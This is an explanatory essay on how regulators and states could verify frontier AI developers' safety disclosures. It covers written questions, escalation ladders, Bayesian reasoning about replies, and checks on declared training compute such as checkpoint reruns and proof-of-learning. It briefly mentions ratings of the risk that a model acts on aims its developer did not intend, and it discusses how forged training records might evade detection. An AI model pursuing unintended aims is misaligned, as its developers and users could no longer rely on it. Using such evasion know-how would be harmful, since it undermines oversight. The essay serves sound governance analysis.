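# Checking frontier AI developers' safety disclosures by written questions, deadlines and escalation

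## What do frontier AI developers disclose about safety, and what does it mean to verify it?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They tell governments and the public how they trained a model, what their safety tests found and what went wrong once people used it. Most of the records behind these statements stay inside the company, so an outsider who wants to check a statement usually has to ask the developer. A regulator, for example, can send written questions, set a deadline, and turn to stronger measures such as an inspection or a fine if the answers are inadequate. Arms control inspectors and regulators of other industries have worked this way for decades. In arms control terms, a statement of fact made to a checker is a declaration, and the checker is the verifier.

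Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, accompanied a declaration of this kind. The two names refer to one model, which the US company released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic concluded from its tests that the model is below a danger level it calls CB-2, meaning that the model could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. The company already treats the model as able to give significant help with known weapons, which is the lower level, CB-1. How could anyone outside Anthropic know whether the CB-2 claim is true?

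*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is an attempt to check Anthropic's determination using only public evidence. The reviewers agreed that the model probably does not cross the CB-2 threshold, but they were uneasy about the evidence. The determination rests mostly on the judgement of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. One automated test, on modelling and designing RNA sequences, may have understated what the model can do because the human participants had more resources. Anthropic gave them two to three hours, and gave the model two hours of tool use, a GPU and one million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.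 Those prices imply a wider gap, $300 to $750 of human time against $50 of tokens, though the comparison is rough either way.

The margin matters because Anthropic was unsure of it in June 2026, when it judged that the previous model, Mythos 5, did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company gave outside testers a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to check some other risks, such as autonomous action, but disclosed no such outside check on chemical and biological risk. The reviewers want an independent assessor to see the non-public data and get answers to follow-up questions. They found this arrangement in a report by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on a recent Anthropic risk report.

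### What developers disclose

A training run is the computation that produces a model from data. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Frontier models require very large training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets its threshold for "large-scale" computing at thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months.

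A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. When a developer releases a model, it reports the results and describes the model's safeguards in a system card. A separate document, the safety framework, sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it promises to do when a model reaches a danger level. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks define danger levels by what a model can do.

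An incident report is a developer's account of something that went wrong. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that model providers can sign, the report should include a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrections. According to a summary of the Code by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that surveys developers' safety practices, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

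| Disclosure | What the developer states | Who receives it | Public? | Who has checked it so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results, safeguards, whether the model reaches a danger level | Anyone | Yes | Outside testers for some risks; for others, only readers of the public text |
| Safety framework | Which risks the developer tests for and how it will respond | Anyone | Yes | METR compared the twelve texts, which is different from checking compliance |
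| Facts about a training run | Computing used, chips, data | Readers of the system card in part; regulators where a law requires it | Partly | No settled method: Baker and colleagues found many of the technologies unbuilt or untested |
| Incident report | What happened, why, and what the developer changed | Authorities, under the EU Code; sometimes the public | Sometimes | Outsiders, case by case |

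Incidents were the least documented part of the public record in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal incident response plans, including protocols for AI safety incidents, but a response plan need not specify what to report. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly published reports on attempts to misuse their models, but these mostly concern users' conduct, so they reveal less about the developers' own failures.

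Some declarations go only to governments. The same survey records that Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the company's second safety standard provides. Google DeepMind wrote that it "aims" to share information with authorities if a model poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

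Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside checking still relies on public information and public products. Public material rarely includes the exact conditions of a test. When developers open their records, they do so under one-off contracts and have considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what the assessor may publish. The paper ranks audits by four assurance levels. At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides. At level 4 the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Several co-authors work for organisations that test or audit AI models, so they have some stake in the demand for audits. Still, the Mythos 5.1 reviewers ran into the gap that the paper describes.

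### Correctness and completeness

A developer's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the developer had to declare.

The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 contained a false statement about ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that researchers use to measure reasoning. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles, but it had trained on a reshuffled mix of the public training and public test puzzles. The card also charted the model's scores on the public test set, which is a poor measure once some of those puzzles have been used in training. Anthropic corrected the statement in a changelog entry of November 24, 2025, and replaced the chart with scores from a semi-private set, on which it said it had not trained. A reader could hardly have caught the error from the card alone,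 because the evidence was in the training data.

An incomplete disclosure can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a developer could declare three training runs, describe each accurately, and leave out a fourth. A developer could also run ten tests for a dangerous ability and report only the eight with reassuring results in its system card. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely settles whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings.

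The distinction comes from nuclear safeguards, the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Baker and colleagues took the IAEA's division as their starting point and adapted it to AI. Their version asks a verifier to establish four things:

- The developer really did the training or other computing that it declared.
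- The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
- Nobody made large undeclared use of the data centres that the verifier knows about.
- No large undeclared data centres or collections of chips exist.

If all four hold, it follows logically that every large-scale use of AI computing obeys the rules. In practice each holds only with some probability, and a cheat needs to get past just one check. A rational cheat picks the weakest. If p₁ to p₄ are the chances of catching a violation at each of the four points, the chance of catching it overall is therefore roughly

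P(detection) ≈ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄).

Suppose a verifier would expose a false account of a training run nine times in ten, but a hidden data centre only two times in ten. A developer bent on cheating then hides the data centre, and the whole system is worth about 20 per cent. (The formula ignores a cheat who spreads small violations over several points. Baker and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds at each point to allow for that.)

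Completeness is usually harder to check than correctness, because the verifier has to look for something nobody has mentioned instead of comparing a statement with the records. An IAEA account says that nuclear safeguards started with the correctness of a state's first report, and that no one can deal effectively with completeness without a high level of cooperation from the state. For two decades inspectors concentrated on the material and sites that states had declared, until the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in 1991 exposed the weakness of this approach.

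Written questions help with completeness because they make a developer say whether it ran other tests. If its system card doesn't mention any, the developer hasn't claimed that there were none. Once a verifier asks "Did you run any other test of this ability, on this model or an earlier version of it?", the developer has to answer, and a "no" is a new declaration that can turn out to be false. The question doesn't find a missing test, but to hide one the developer would have to lie to the verifier, and a leaked document or a former employee could later expose the lie.

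### A true declaration and a safe model

People who argue publicly about AI safety often treat three separate questions as one: whether a declaration is true, whether the developer kept its own rules, and whether the model is safe.

Verification can establish whether the facts stated in a declaration are true. The CB-2 finding is partly fact and partly judgement. A verifier with access to the records can check the number of experts, their ratings and the model's time limit. Anthropic's conclusion that these facts place the model below CB-2 is a judgement. A verifier can ask for the reasoning and look for flaws in it, but can't confirm the conclusion from logs. Some judgements also rest on earlier ones. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 (roughly, the risk that the model acts on aims its developer did not intend) as very low, partly because it had already rated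 the more capable Fable 5 that way. If the earlier rating was wrong, the later one loses much of its support.

Verification helps establish whether a developer kept its rules, because a verifier needs the facts before it can apply a rule to them. A developer can be honest and still break a rule, as in Baker and colleagues' example of one that openly declares training data containing prohibited biological sequences. In California, Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But the facts may not be enough to settle whether a developer has complied. OpenAI's framework refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Anthropic's, in the version that METR compared, to the ability to "substantially uplift" state weapons programmes. Two careful readers could accept every test result and still disagree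 about whether a model has reached such a level. xAI and Magic relied more on numerical benchmarks, which are easier to check but may measure the wrong thing. All twelve frameworks also allow for revisions, so a verifier has to establish which version applied on the day in question.

A developer can also fully comply with weak rules. In December 2025, only eight of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting a model's development, and a company that never promised to halt can continue without breaking a promise.

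Verifying a developer's disclosure does not establish that the model is safe. A verifier might prove that a developer trained a model with fewer than some number of FLOP, or that the model scored below some threshold on a test. Baker and colleagues state that someone would still have to show that the compute limit or test threshold corresponds to the danger. In the Mythos 5.1 case, everything Anthropic reported about the RNA test could be accurate, and the model might still do much better with a larger budget. Conversely, the sentence about the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles was false, but the error gave no reason to think Claude Opus 4.5 was dangerous.

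A true declaration is still useful because outside experts need correct facts to argue productively about safety. For example, they need to know that there were three chemical weapons specialists before they can argue about whether that is enough.

### Regulators and companies, states and states

The verifier may be a regulator, which has legal authority to question a company. The European Commission, for instance, can demand information from model providers under the EU's AI Act. The company also operates in the regulator's market and usually wants to stay there.

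States may also question each other, under a treaty or a looser agreement. The verifier can be an international body, like the IAEA, or the other party, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with arms agreements. Verification is harder in this setting because a state determined to hide a violation can put pressure on the employees who might expose it. Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work even against such a state. Private companies also hold many of the records, so a government may have to get its answer from a developer before it can reply. If the answer proves false, the state that asked has to work out whether the government knew. When a finding is unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier request clarification before trying anything more intrusive.

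## How does an escalating clarification procedure work?

A clarification request is a written question about a declaration, with a deadline for the answer. It is the first step of an escalation ladder, followed by closer investigation, inspection, restriction and finally a penalty. Most cases should end in the early steps, because most anomalies have an innocent cause and a question takes far less work than an inspection.

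### One cycle, from anomaly to closure

Suppose a developer's system card describes eight tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, all with reassuring results. A few weeks later, a former employee mentions a ninth test in a conference talk. The talk is an anomaly, an observation that doesn't fit the developer's declaration, which in this case is the system card.

When the verifier's analysts hear something that seems to contradict a system card, they log what they heard, when and from whom, and which sentence it seems to contradict, and they decide whether to pursue it. In *Verification*, a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Allan Krass divided arms treaty verification into stages: gathering data, processing and analysing it, deciding whether an event is a violation, weighing how much it matters, and responding. A question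 to the responsible party belongs in the middle stages, when analysts have a suspicion and need more evidence. Krass thought such questions were an excellent source of information that states used too rarely.

The verifier then writes the question, and someone with authority over the case approves it. A good question would ask for every other test of this ability, with the date, model version and score of each, and the reason it was omitted. Numbering the items makes it obvious if the developer skips one. The verifier keeps a record of the exact wording, since it can hold the developer only to the question it asked.

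Some treaties specify the deadline; otherwise the verifier sets it. The developer needs enough time to find its records, but a very long deadline gives a dishonest developer time to fabricate them. If the developer wants an extension, the verifier decides whether to grant it and notes the reason.

The developer decides what to send back. It might explain that the ninth test was a trial of the testing software on an unfinished model, so the scores were meaningless. That explanation is only another declaration, and the evidence for it would be the test log, with its date and model version, and the engineers' messages about the trial from that week. The verifier files the reply and its attachments unaltered, with the name of the person responsible for them.

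The next step is the assessment. A regulator makes its own finding, which the company can usually challenge in court. The nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had no regulator or court to do this. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain that each state decided for itself whether the other was complying, and that these assessments were almost always a matter of judgement and sometimes political. Whoever decides should write down the reasons and any remaining doubt. Krass also discussed proposals for an internal devil's advocate, a group that would challenge the agency's prevailing view, though he worried that political pressure could corrupt the group.

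If the reply is good enough, the verifier closes the case and records why. The developer may also correct its system card. The verifier keeps the file in case a later leak contradicts the reply. If the reply isn't good enough, the verifier tells the developer what is missing and either asks a narrower question or moves to the next escalation step.

### The five steps

Baker and colleagues list five options for a verifier whose evidence is inconclusive, in rising order of severity.

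| Step | What the verifier does | Purpose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Asks the party to explain | Settle simple issues | Staff time; the question may reveal what the verifier knows |
| Focused investigation | Applies its usual methods more intensively to the organisation, site, activity or employees in doubt | Find clearer evidence, or fail to find it | More money and effort than general checking could justify |
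| More intrusive verification | Uses methods that the rules normally exclude | Resolve a doubt that the usual methods cannot | Exposure of secrets |
| Precautionary pause | Demands that the party switch off some or all of its AI computing | Make sure that no violation continues on declared machines during the investigation | Lost computing and delayed work |
| Partial penalty or threat | Applies part of a penalty, or applies it with some probability | Deter a party from adding up many ambiguous violations | An innocent party may pay |

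In a focused investigation, the verifier might interview more employees, take larger random samples of chips or computing jobs, or run new technical tests. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear facility re-establish its physical inventory, which takes time and money. Baker and colleagues see this burden as useful because a developer that wants to avoid such investigations has a reason to make its declarations carefully.

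More intrusive verification means giving up some confidentiality. In the most protective arrangement, the verifier learns from an automated test only whether the developer complied. The developer could agree to let the test release more, but even a few kilobytes might leak an algorithm or some training data. The two sides could also let people examine the declarations directly, starting with the developer's own employees. As a last resort, the verifier would read the developer's code.

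A pause is for emergencies. Baker and colleagues elsewhere price an H100, a high-end AI chip, at $2 an hour. At that price, switching off 100,000 of them for two weeks would waste about $67 million of computing and also delay the developer's work. The pause would provide no information about machines the developer had hidden.

The last step, a partial penalty for unresolved cases, deals with a developer that keeps each violation too small or too unclear to prove. If the full penalty were $100 million and each unresolved case cost a tenth of that, ten such cases would cost as much as one proven violation. An honest developer with poor records would also pay $10 million for each unresolved case, which is a strong reason to try the other steps first.

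Baker and colleagues only sketch this procedure. They don't set deadlines, say how suspicious the verifier should be before escalating, or say who would approve the escalation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey many of the same technical methods but don't cover enforcement. A real procedure would therefore have to borrow its rules for deadlines and escalation from other fields or invent them.

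### Why ask before inspecting?

In the US–Russian treaties, most of the issues that either side raised were fairly technical, and Podvig and Woolf report that the parties could settle them with an explanation or a change of procedure. In the SIPRI book, Krass likewise expected the great majority of violations to be accidental, unauthorised or technical, and to threaten nobody. In one of his examples, which came to light in 1975, CIA researchers had hidden samples of biological toxins after President Nixon ordered the destruction of all such stocks. This put the United States in breach even though its president had tried to comply. Krass warned that a public accusation in such a case makes officials defend the culprits, when a private question might have led them to fix the problem.

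Checks on AI will also turn up anomalies with innocent explanations. A verifier that re-runs a declared model on the same input may get a different output because the chips added the numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding errors. Someone has to ask which software and settings the developer used before drawing conclusions from the mismatch.

Inspection also exposes secrets unrelated to the suspicion. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips may learn about its customers, its security and the developer's next model. But physical inspections could start immediately, while Scher and Thiergart expect most of the technical methods to need years of research. A verifier that starts soon may therefore rely on inspections more than it would like, and it will need an easy way to choose where to send its inspectors.

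Questions can also give away information. When the United States complained in the early 1980s that Soviet engineers were encrypting the radio data from missile tests, the Soviet side reportedly asked which data the Americans needed but couldn't get. According to SIPRI, the US delegation was reluctant to answer because answering would have revealed how well its listening equipment worked. An AI verifier faces the same problem whenever its suspicion comes from a whistleblower. In the invented case, asking about "the ninth test" could expose a source if the tip had come in confidence. Asking about every test of the ability gives away less. But a guilty developer learns from any question that someone is looking, so the verifier may have to secure the records before asking.

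### How much does an answer tell the verifier?

In a hypothetical example, a verifier receives 2,000 declarations, of which 100 (5%) conceal a violation. Anomalies appear in 90% of the declarations that conceal a violation and 20% of the honest ones. The verifier therefore sees 470 declarations with anomalies, 90 from violators and 380 from honest parties. An anomaly raises the chance of a violation from 5% to about 19%, but about four in five of the declarations under suspicion are still honest.

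The verifier now asks all 470 parties for an explanation with documents. Honest parties can document an innocent explanation 90% of the time, and violators can fake one 30% of the time. This means 342 honest parties and 27 violators give good replies, so a good reply lowers the chance of a violation to about 7%. Bad replies come from 38 honest parties and 63 violators, so a bad reply raises the chance to about 62%.

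The general rule is Bayes' theorem, in the form that uses odds:

odds of a violation after the reply = odds before × P(this reply | violation) / P(this reply | honest).

The fraction on the right measures how much the reply changes the odds. It is 0.3/0.9 for a good reply, which cuts the odds to a third, and 0.7/0.1 for a bad reply, which multiplies them by seven. If violators could fake a good reply 90% of the time, as often as honest parties give one, both fractions would equal one and the verifier would learn nothing from the reply.

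| Violators who can fake a good reply | Chance of a violation after a good reply | Chance of a violation after a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 69% |
| 30% | 7% | 62% |
| 60% | 14% | 49% |
| 90% | 19% | 19% |

A question is more useful the harder its answer is to fake. Asking a developer "Are you confident that your testing was adequate?" is useless, because every developer will say yes. A request for the original log of a particular test is more useful, especially if the verifier can compare the log with records that the developer doesn't control. Krass noted that a state that declares false military data has to keep two sets of accounts, because it needs the true figures itself. A large fraud also requires many people to keep quiet, and the other side's intelligence agencies may have their own figures. A developer that lied about a large training run would face similar difficulties.

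The value of the answer also depends on whether honest parties can document their explanations. If only half of the honest parties could, a bad reply would raise the estimated chance of a violation from 19% to just 25%. This is a good reason to tell developers in advance which records to keep.

With the original numbers, a verifier that inspected only after a bad reply would make 101 inspections instead of 470. If inspections never failed, it would catch 63 violators instead of 90. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed violation could do. It probably is for a minor reporting rule, but for a rule against helping people build biological weapons, the verifier might also want to inspect some of the parties that gave good replies.

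Because questions cost little, the verifier can also respond to weak signals. If it reacted only to glaring anomalies, say ones that appear in 60% of violations and 5% of honest cases, it would have fewer false alarms and only 155 cases to look into instead of 470. But it would fail to question 40 of the 100 violators, compared with 10 before. An agency that can inspect but not ask has to accept a tradeoff like this because it can't afford to inspect everyone.

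These percentages are made up, and a real verifier would have to estimate its own. It also can't multiply the odds again for each new reply if the replies share a source, because three documents copied from the same forged log provide about as much evidence as one.

### The case for a standing commission

Baker and colleagues cite Krass for the view that a permanent consultative commission makes the first step work better. In the conclusion of the SIPRI book, Krass called continuing consultation "perhaps the most important form of co-operation" between parties to a treaty. He wanted a commission of highly qualified experts to deal promptly and objectively with ambiguities, misunderstandings and technical violations. He thought no one should make a formal charge until the commission had done its work, and that the dispute would then pass to diplomats or, in the worst case, to soldiers.

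His model was the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created under their first agreements to limit nuclear weapons, signed in 1972. It included diplomats, military officers, technical specialists and intelligence staff, and it had to meet in Geneva at least twice a year. Its members worked in confidence and assumed that both countries wanted the agreements to survive. They could raise a problem before either government had taken a public position, and they could agree on detailed rules to prevent the same misunderstanding from recurring.

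Keeping the commission apart from formal charges also makes it easier for a party to admit a mistake, because the commission is trying to save the agreement rather than prepare a case against the party. A domestic regulator often both asks the questions and imposes the fines, and a company that knows this will have its lawyers draft every reply.

The main objection is that a commission can become an excuse for weak checking. *The Verification Issue*, a critique by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, says that US officials in the 1970s relaxed their standards partly because they expected satisfactory answers from the commission. Krass, however, wrote that most observers thought the commission generally successful in the 1970s, as long as one remembered that it could deal only with ambiguities and misunderstandings. I think the danger is real, but the objection is mistaken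 about the commission's purpose, which was to explain things like a suspicious radar signal after somebody else had detected them.

### Silence, partial answers and refusals

A developer may miss the deadline, answer only part of the question, or refuse outright. Adverse inference means treating such a failure as evidence against the developer. Without it, a guilty developer could stop the procedure by saying nothing. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. US arms control planners once expected on-site inspections to work mainly in this way, because a guilty state would refuse the inspectors and the refusal would signal a violation.

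Honest parties also refuse requests, and SIPRI lists as reasons military secrets, commercial secrets, and the suspicion that the other side is asking only to harass or embarrass them. Soviet negotiators raised this worry in the talks that led to the 1972 agreements, when the United States suggested inspections on request. They were willing to let a state invite inspectors but feared the political consequences of refusing a request, even if both sides agreed that refusal was not a violation. A state that wanted to leave a treaty could also make demands it knew the other side would reject, then blame the other side for the treaty's collapse.

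How strongly a refusal suggests a violation depends on how often honest parties refuse. If 60% of violators and 30% of honest parties refused to answer questions about the 470 anomalies, a refusal would raise the chance of a violation from 19% to 32%, and about two-thirds of those who refused would be honest. If only 5% of honest parties refused, the chance would rise to 74%. The verifier can therefore make refusals more informative by removing honest parties' reasons for refusing.

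A developer has a much weaker case for refusing to answer on grounds of secrecy if it can share the answer safely. For example, it could show a sensitive log to a few cleared experts on its own premises, or run an agreed test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart think minimal versions of this could be available soon, but warn that today's chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

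An impartial commission could also screen the demand before it goes out. Krass thought even a commission with no power to block demands would discourage frivolous ones, because a state would look bad if it went ahead after the commission found its evidence too weak. When negotiators discussed the idea for a nuclear test ban, influential members of the US Congress disliked it because foreigners might overrule American experts.

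A third option, suggested by Baker and colleagues, is to define non-cooperation as a procedural violation, so that the verifier can penalise a failure to answer without claiming to know the reason for it. I think this is the fairest option for a first refusal. Krass wanted "innocent until proven guilty" to be an integral part of the process, and a verifier can respect that while still treating the refusal as a reason to investigate.

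The verifier should be more patient with partial answers. A developer might supply the date and score of the ninth test but withhold the test questions because they describe how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The verifier should accept what the developer supplied, record the gap, and ask whether one qualified biologist could read the questions. If the developer refuses that too and gives no reason, the verifier should start counting the gap against it. The verifier should also be more suspicious if the developer answers every easy item but leaves out the one that could contradict its system card.

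## How can a declared training run be checked?

The size of a training run helps decide which legal duties a developer has, so a developer close to a legal threshold has a reason to declare a low figure. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer then has extra obligations. Under California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Both laws count more than the main run. A recital of the AI Act includes generating synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and the Californian law includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

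Engineers usually estimate the figure with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much computing again, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6 operations. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts.)

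A verifier can make a second estimate from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the running time and the utilisation (the share of maximum speed that goes into useful training work). If the two estimates differ a lot, the verifier can ask the developer to explain the difference.

### A run that doesn't fill the cluster

Suppose a developer has a cluster of 20,000 chips, each with a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The cluster ran for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and the verifier assumes a utilisation of 40%. By that estimate, the cluster did about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of useful work. The developer declares one model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters, trained on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, which accounts for 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

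The missing 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP equals about 38 days of the cluster's work and would exceed the EU threshold by itself. It could train a second model with three quarters as many parameters as the first on almost as much data.

There are also innocent explanations. The chips may have run at 23% utilisation instead of 40%, in which case training the declared model would have taken all 90 days. Baker and colleagues report that developers commonly reach about 50% in training, but that utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90% depending on the work and the hardware. The developer may also have lost time to failed runs, or used the chips for smaller experiments or to generate training data.

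| Explanation | Question to the developer | Records that would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation was 23% | How many tokens did the run process each day, and what slowed it down? | Training log with tokens per second; reports of network faults | The same code reaches 40% on similar chips |
| Some runs failed | When did each run start and stop, and what happened to its weights? | Crash reports; abandoned checkpoints with dates | A later model started from an "abandoned" checkpoint |
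| Smaller experiments | Which were the ten largest, and how much computing did each use? | The cluster's job log; the resulting models | One "experiment" takes up most of the 38 days |
| Generating data | Which model produced the data, how many tokens, and what were they for? | The generated text, including what the developer threw away | Far too little text for the time spent |

The verifier can check some of these answers with arithmetic. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so if the declared model had spent the 38 days generating text at 40% utilisation, it would have produced about 33 trillion tokens, more than twice its own training data. Generation often runs less efficiently than training, but even at 10% utilisation the developer should be able to show about 8 trillion tokens. If the declared model was trained on that text, the developer's declared total is too low,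 because the EU recital includes the computing used to generate it.

The gap might well have more than one cause. At 30% utilisation, for example, it would shrink to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which failed runs and experiments could plausibly fill. The verifier therefore needs a list of everything the cluster did. It might ask for every job that used more than 1,000 chip-days, with its start and end times, the code version, the checkpoint it started from, and where the resulting weights are now. At 40% utilisation, a developer would need nearly 300 jobs just below that cut-off to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

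All these records come from the developer, which could have altered them. If the answers leave doubts, the verifier can move up the escalation ladder and look for evidence over which the developer has less control.

### Which methods check what

That evidence has to cover the four subgoals that Baker and colleagues set for a verifier. Checking the declared model's properties mostly means running safety tests on it. The other three subgoals concern how the developer used its chips and need different methods, because even perfect proof that the declared run took place wouldn't explain the missing 38 days.

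| Method | What it can establish | What it exposes | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning sampled segments | The declared training took place as described | Data, code and weights, unless a protected cluster does the work | Tested on small models |
| Accounting for computing with power meters | Known chips did no large undeclared work | When and how hard the chips worked | Ordinary meters exist; reliable conversion from power to FLOP does not |
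| Network taps | What the chips exchanged, and so what work they did | Potentially all the data on the cables | In research; the strongest kind needs redesigned hardware |
| Chip security features | Which code and data a chip used, and the results of approved tests | Little, if the security holds | Limited versions, probably breakable |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Nobody has assembled a large hidden cluster | Where the chips are and who owns them | Inspections could start now; older chips are hard to trace |
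| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any of the four subgoals | What employees tell the verifier | Available now, with unknown reliability |

### Rerunning parts of the training

Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at points during training. A verifier can load one checkpoint, train it on the data the developer says came next, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Small differences in rounding prevent an exact match, so the verifier compares the mismatch with the distance the parameters moved between the two checkpoints, and accepts the result if the relative mismatch is below a set tolerance.

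The verifier needs the developer's training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls this record a "training transcript". Rerunning the whole training run would cost as much as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

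Checking a random sample of segments takes much less computation than checking the whole run, but it is reliable only if the developer can't change the record after learning which segments the verifier has chosen. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a scheme in which the developer commits to its records with a hash tree, which reduces a large set of files to one short code that changes if any file changes. The verifier later picks batches to check, and the developer has to produce files that match the code.

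If a fraction s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier reruns k of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one fabricated segment is

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

A verifier needs 59 reruns for a 95% chance of detection if 5% of the segments are fabricated, and 299 if only 1% are. The many reruns needed to detect small fabrications are one reason Baker and colleagues limit their aims to large-scale violations.

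For the invented run, suppose the developer saved 1,000 checkpoints and the verifier has its own cluster of 1,000 similar chips. Rerunning 59 segments would take the verifier about two months. With 10,000 checkpoints, the segments would be shorter and rerunning 59 of them would take six days. But the checkpoints would take up 48 petabytes, at roughly 12 bytes per parameter for the weights and the optimiser's working data. To avoid storing so many checkpoints, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could retrain a chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints at closer intervals. The verifier could then pick a smaller piece of that segment, and they could repeat the procedure until the piece is small enough for the verifier to rerun.

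Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, the best-known version of the method, in 2021 so that a developer could prove it had trained a model and therefore owned it. Other researchers soon showed that some of these proofs could be forged for less than the cost of honest training. A regulator also has to consider developers willing to spend more than honest training would cost to hide what they did.

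Choi and colleagues tried to meet this harder standard, which they called proof-of-training-data. They made the starting parameters and the order of the data depend on a code calculated from the dataset, so a developer couldn't choose either freely. They also found that, for a short time, a language model predicts text it has just trained on better than comparable text it hasn't seen. A verifier can check for this effect at each checkpoint without retraining anything.

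Choi and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, 18 in all. The memory trace appeared where expected, and also in published checkpoints of other models with up to a billion parameters. When they left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data, a test using 1% of the data distinguished the altered segments from the unaltered ones across 20 repetitions. These tests took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

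Extra data was harder to detect. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment, the memory test didn't detect it, because a verifier can't test for text it doesn't have. The addition did cause an unusually large change in the parameters, and retraining the segment confirmed the discrepancy. They acknowledged that smaller additions could escape detection and that their protocol isn't provably secure. The protocol detected all the attacks published by 2023, but Baker and colleagues later listed other kinds of forgery that might need new defences.

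A newer experiment, *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), combined a statistical check of the training log with reruns of random segments. It tested this system on 2,700 submitted runs covering three types of neural network. Some runs were honest, and others were tampered with or invented. The system scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a checker misses cheats or accuses honest people. It rejected at most 4.4% of the honest runs. For the attacks tested, most of this accuracy came from the reruns, and some invented records scored as normal as honest ones on every statistical detector tried.

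The reruns took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the whole procedure used 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as one full retraining, mainly because the verifier trained a reference model for the statistical check. That would be infeasible at frontier scale, so a regulator would probably want only the reruns.

The networks in *SciCheck* had 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, about a millionth as many as the invented model. The GPT-2 experiment used roughly 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the EU threshold is about 1.5 million times higher. Choi and colleagues saw the memory effect grow stronger in larger models, which is encouraging. But these experiments can't show whether a company or a state with a large budget could defeat the tests.

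Confidentiality is another obstacle. Choi and colleagues assumed that the developer would hand over its data, code and weights, which few developers would do willingly. Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster that both sides guard, where the verifier controls the machines and the developer controls what information leaves the room. This would prevent the verifier from taking the model, but someone would first have to build and secure the cluster.

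### Accounting for the remaining time

In compute accounting, the verifier adds up the developer's declared work and compares it with what the chips could have done. A simple version counts chip-hours. The invented cluster had 43.2 million chip-hours, and the declared run needs 25 million at 40% utilisation. The remaining 18.2 million would cost about $36 million at the H100 price of $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues use.

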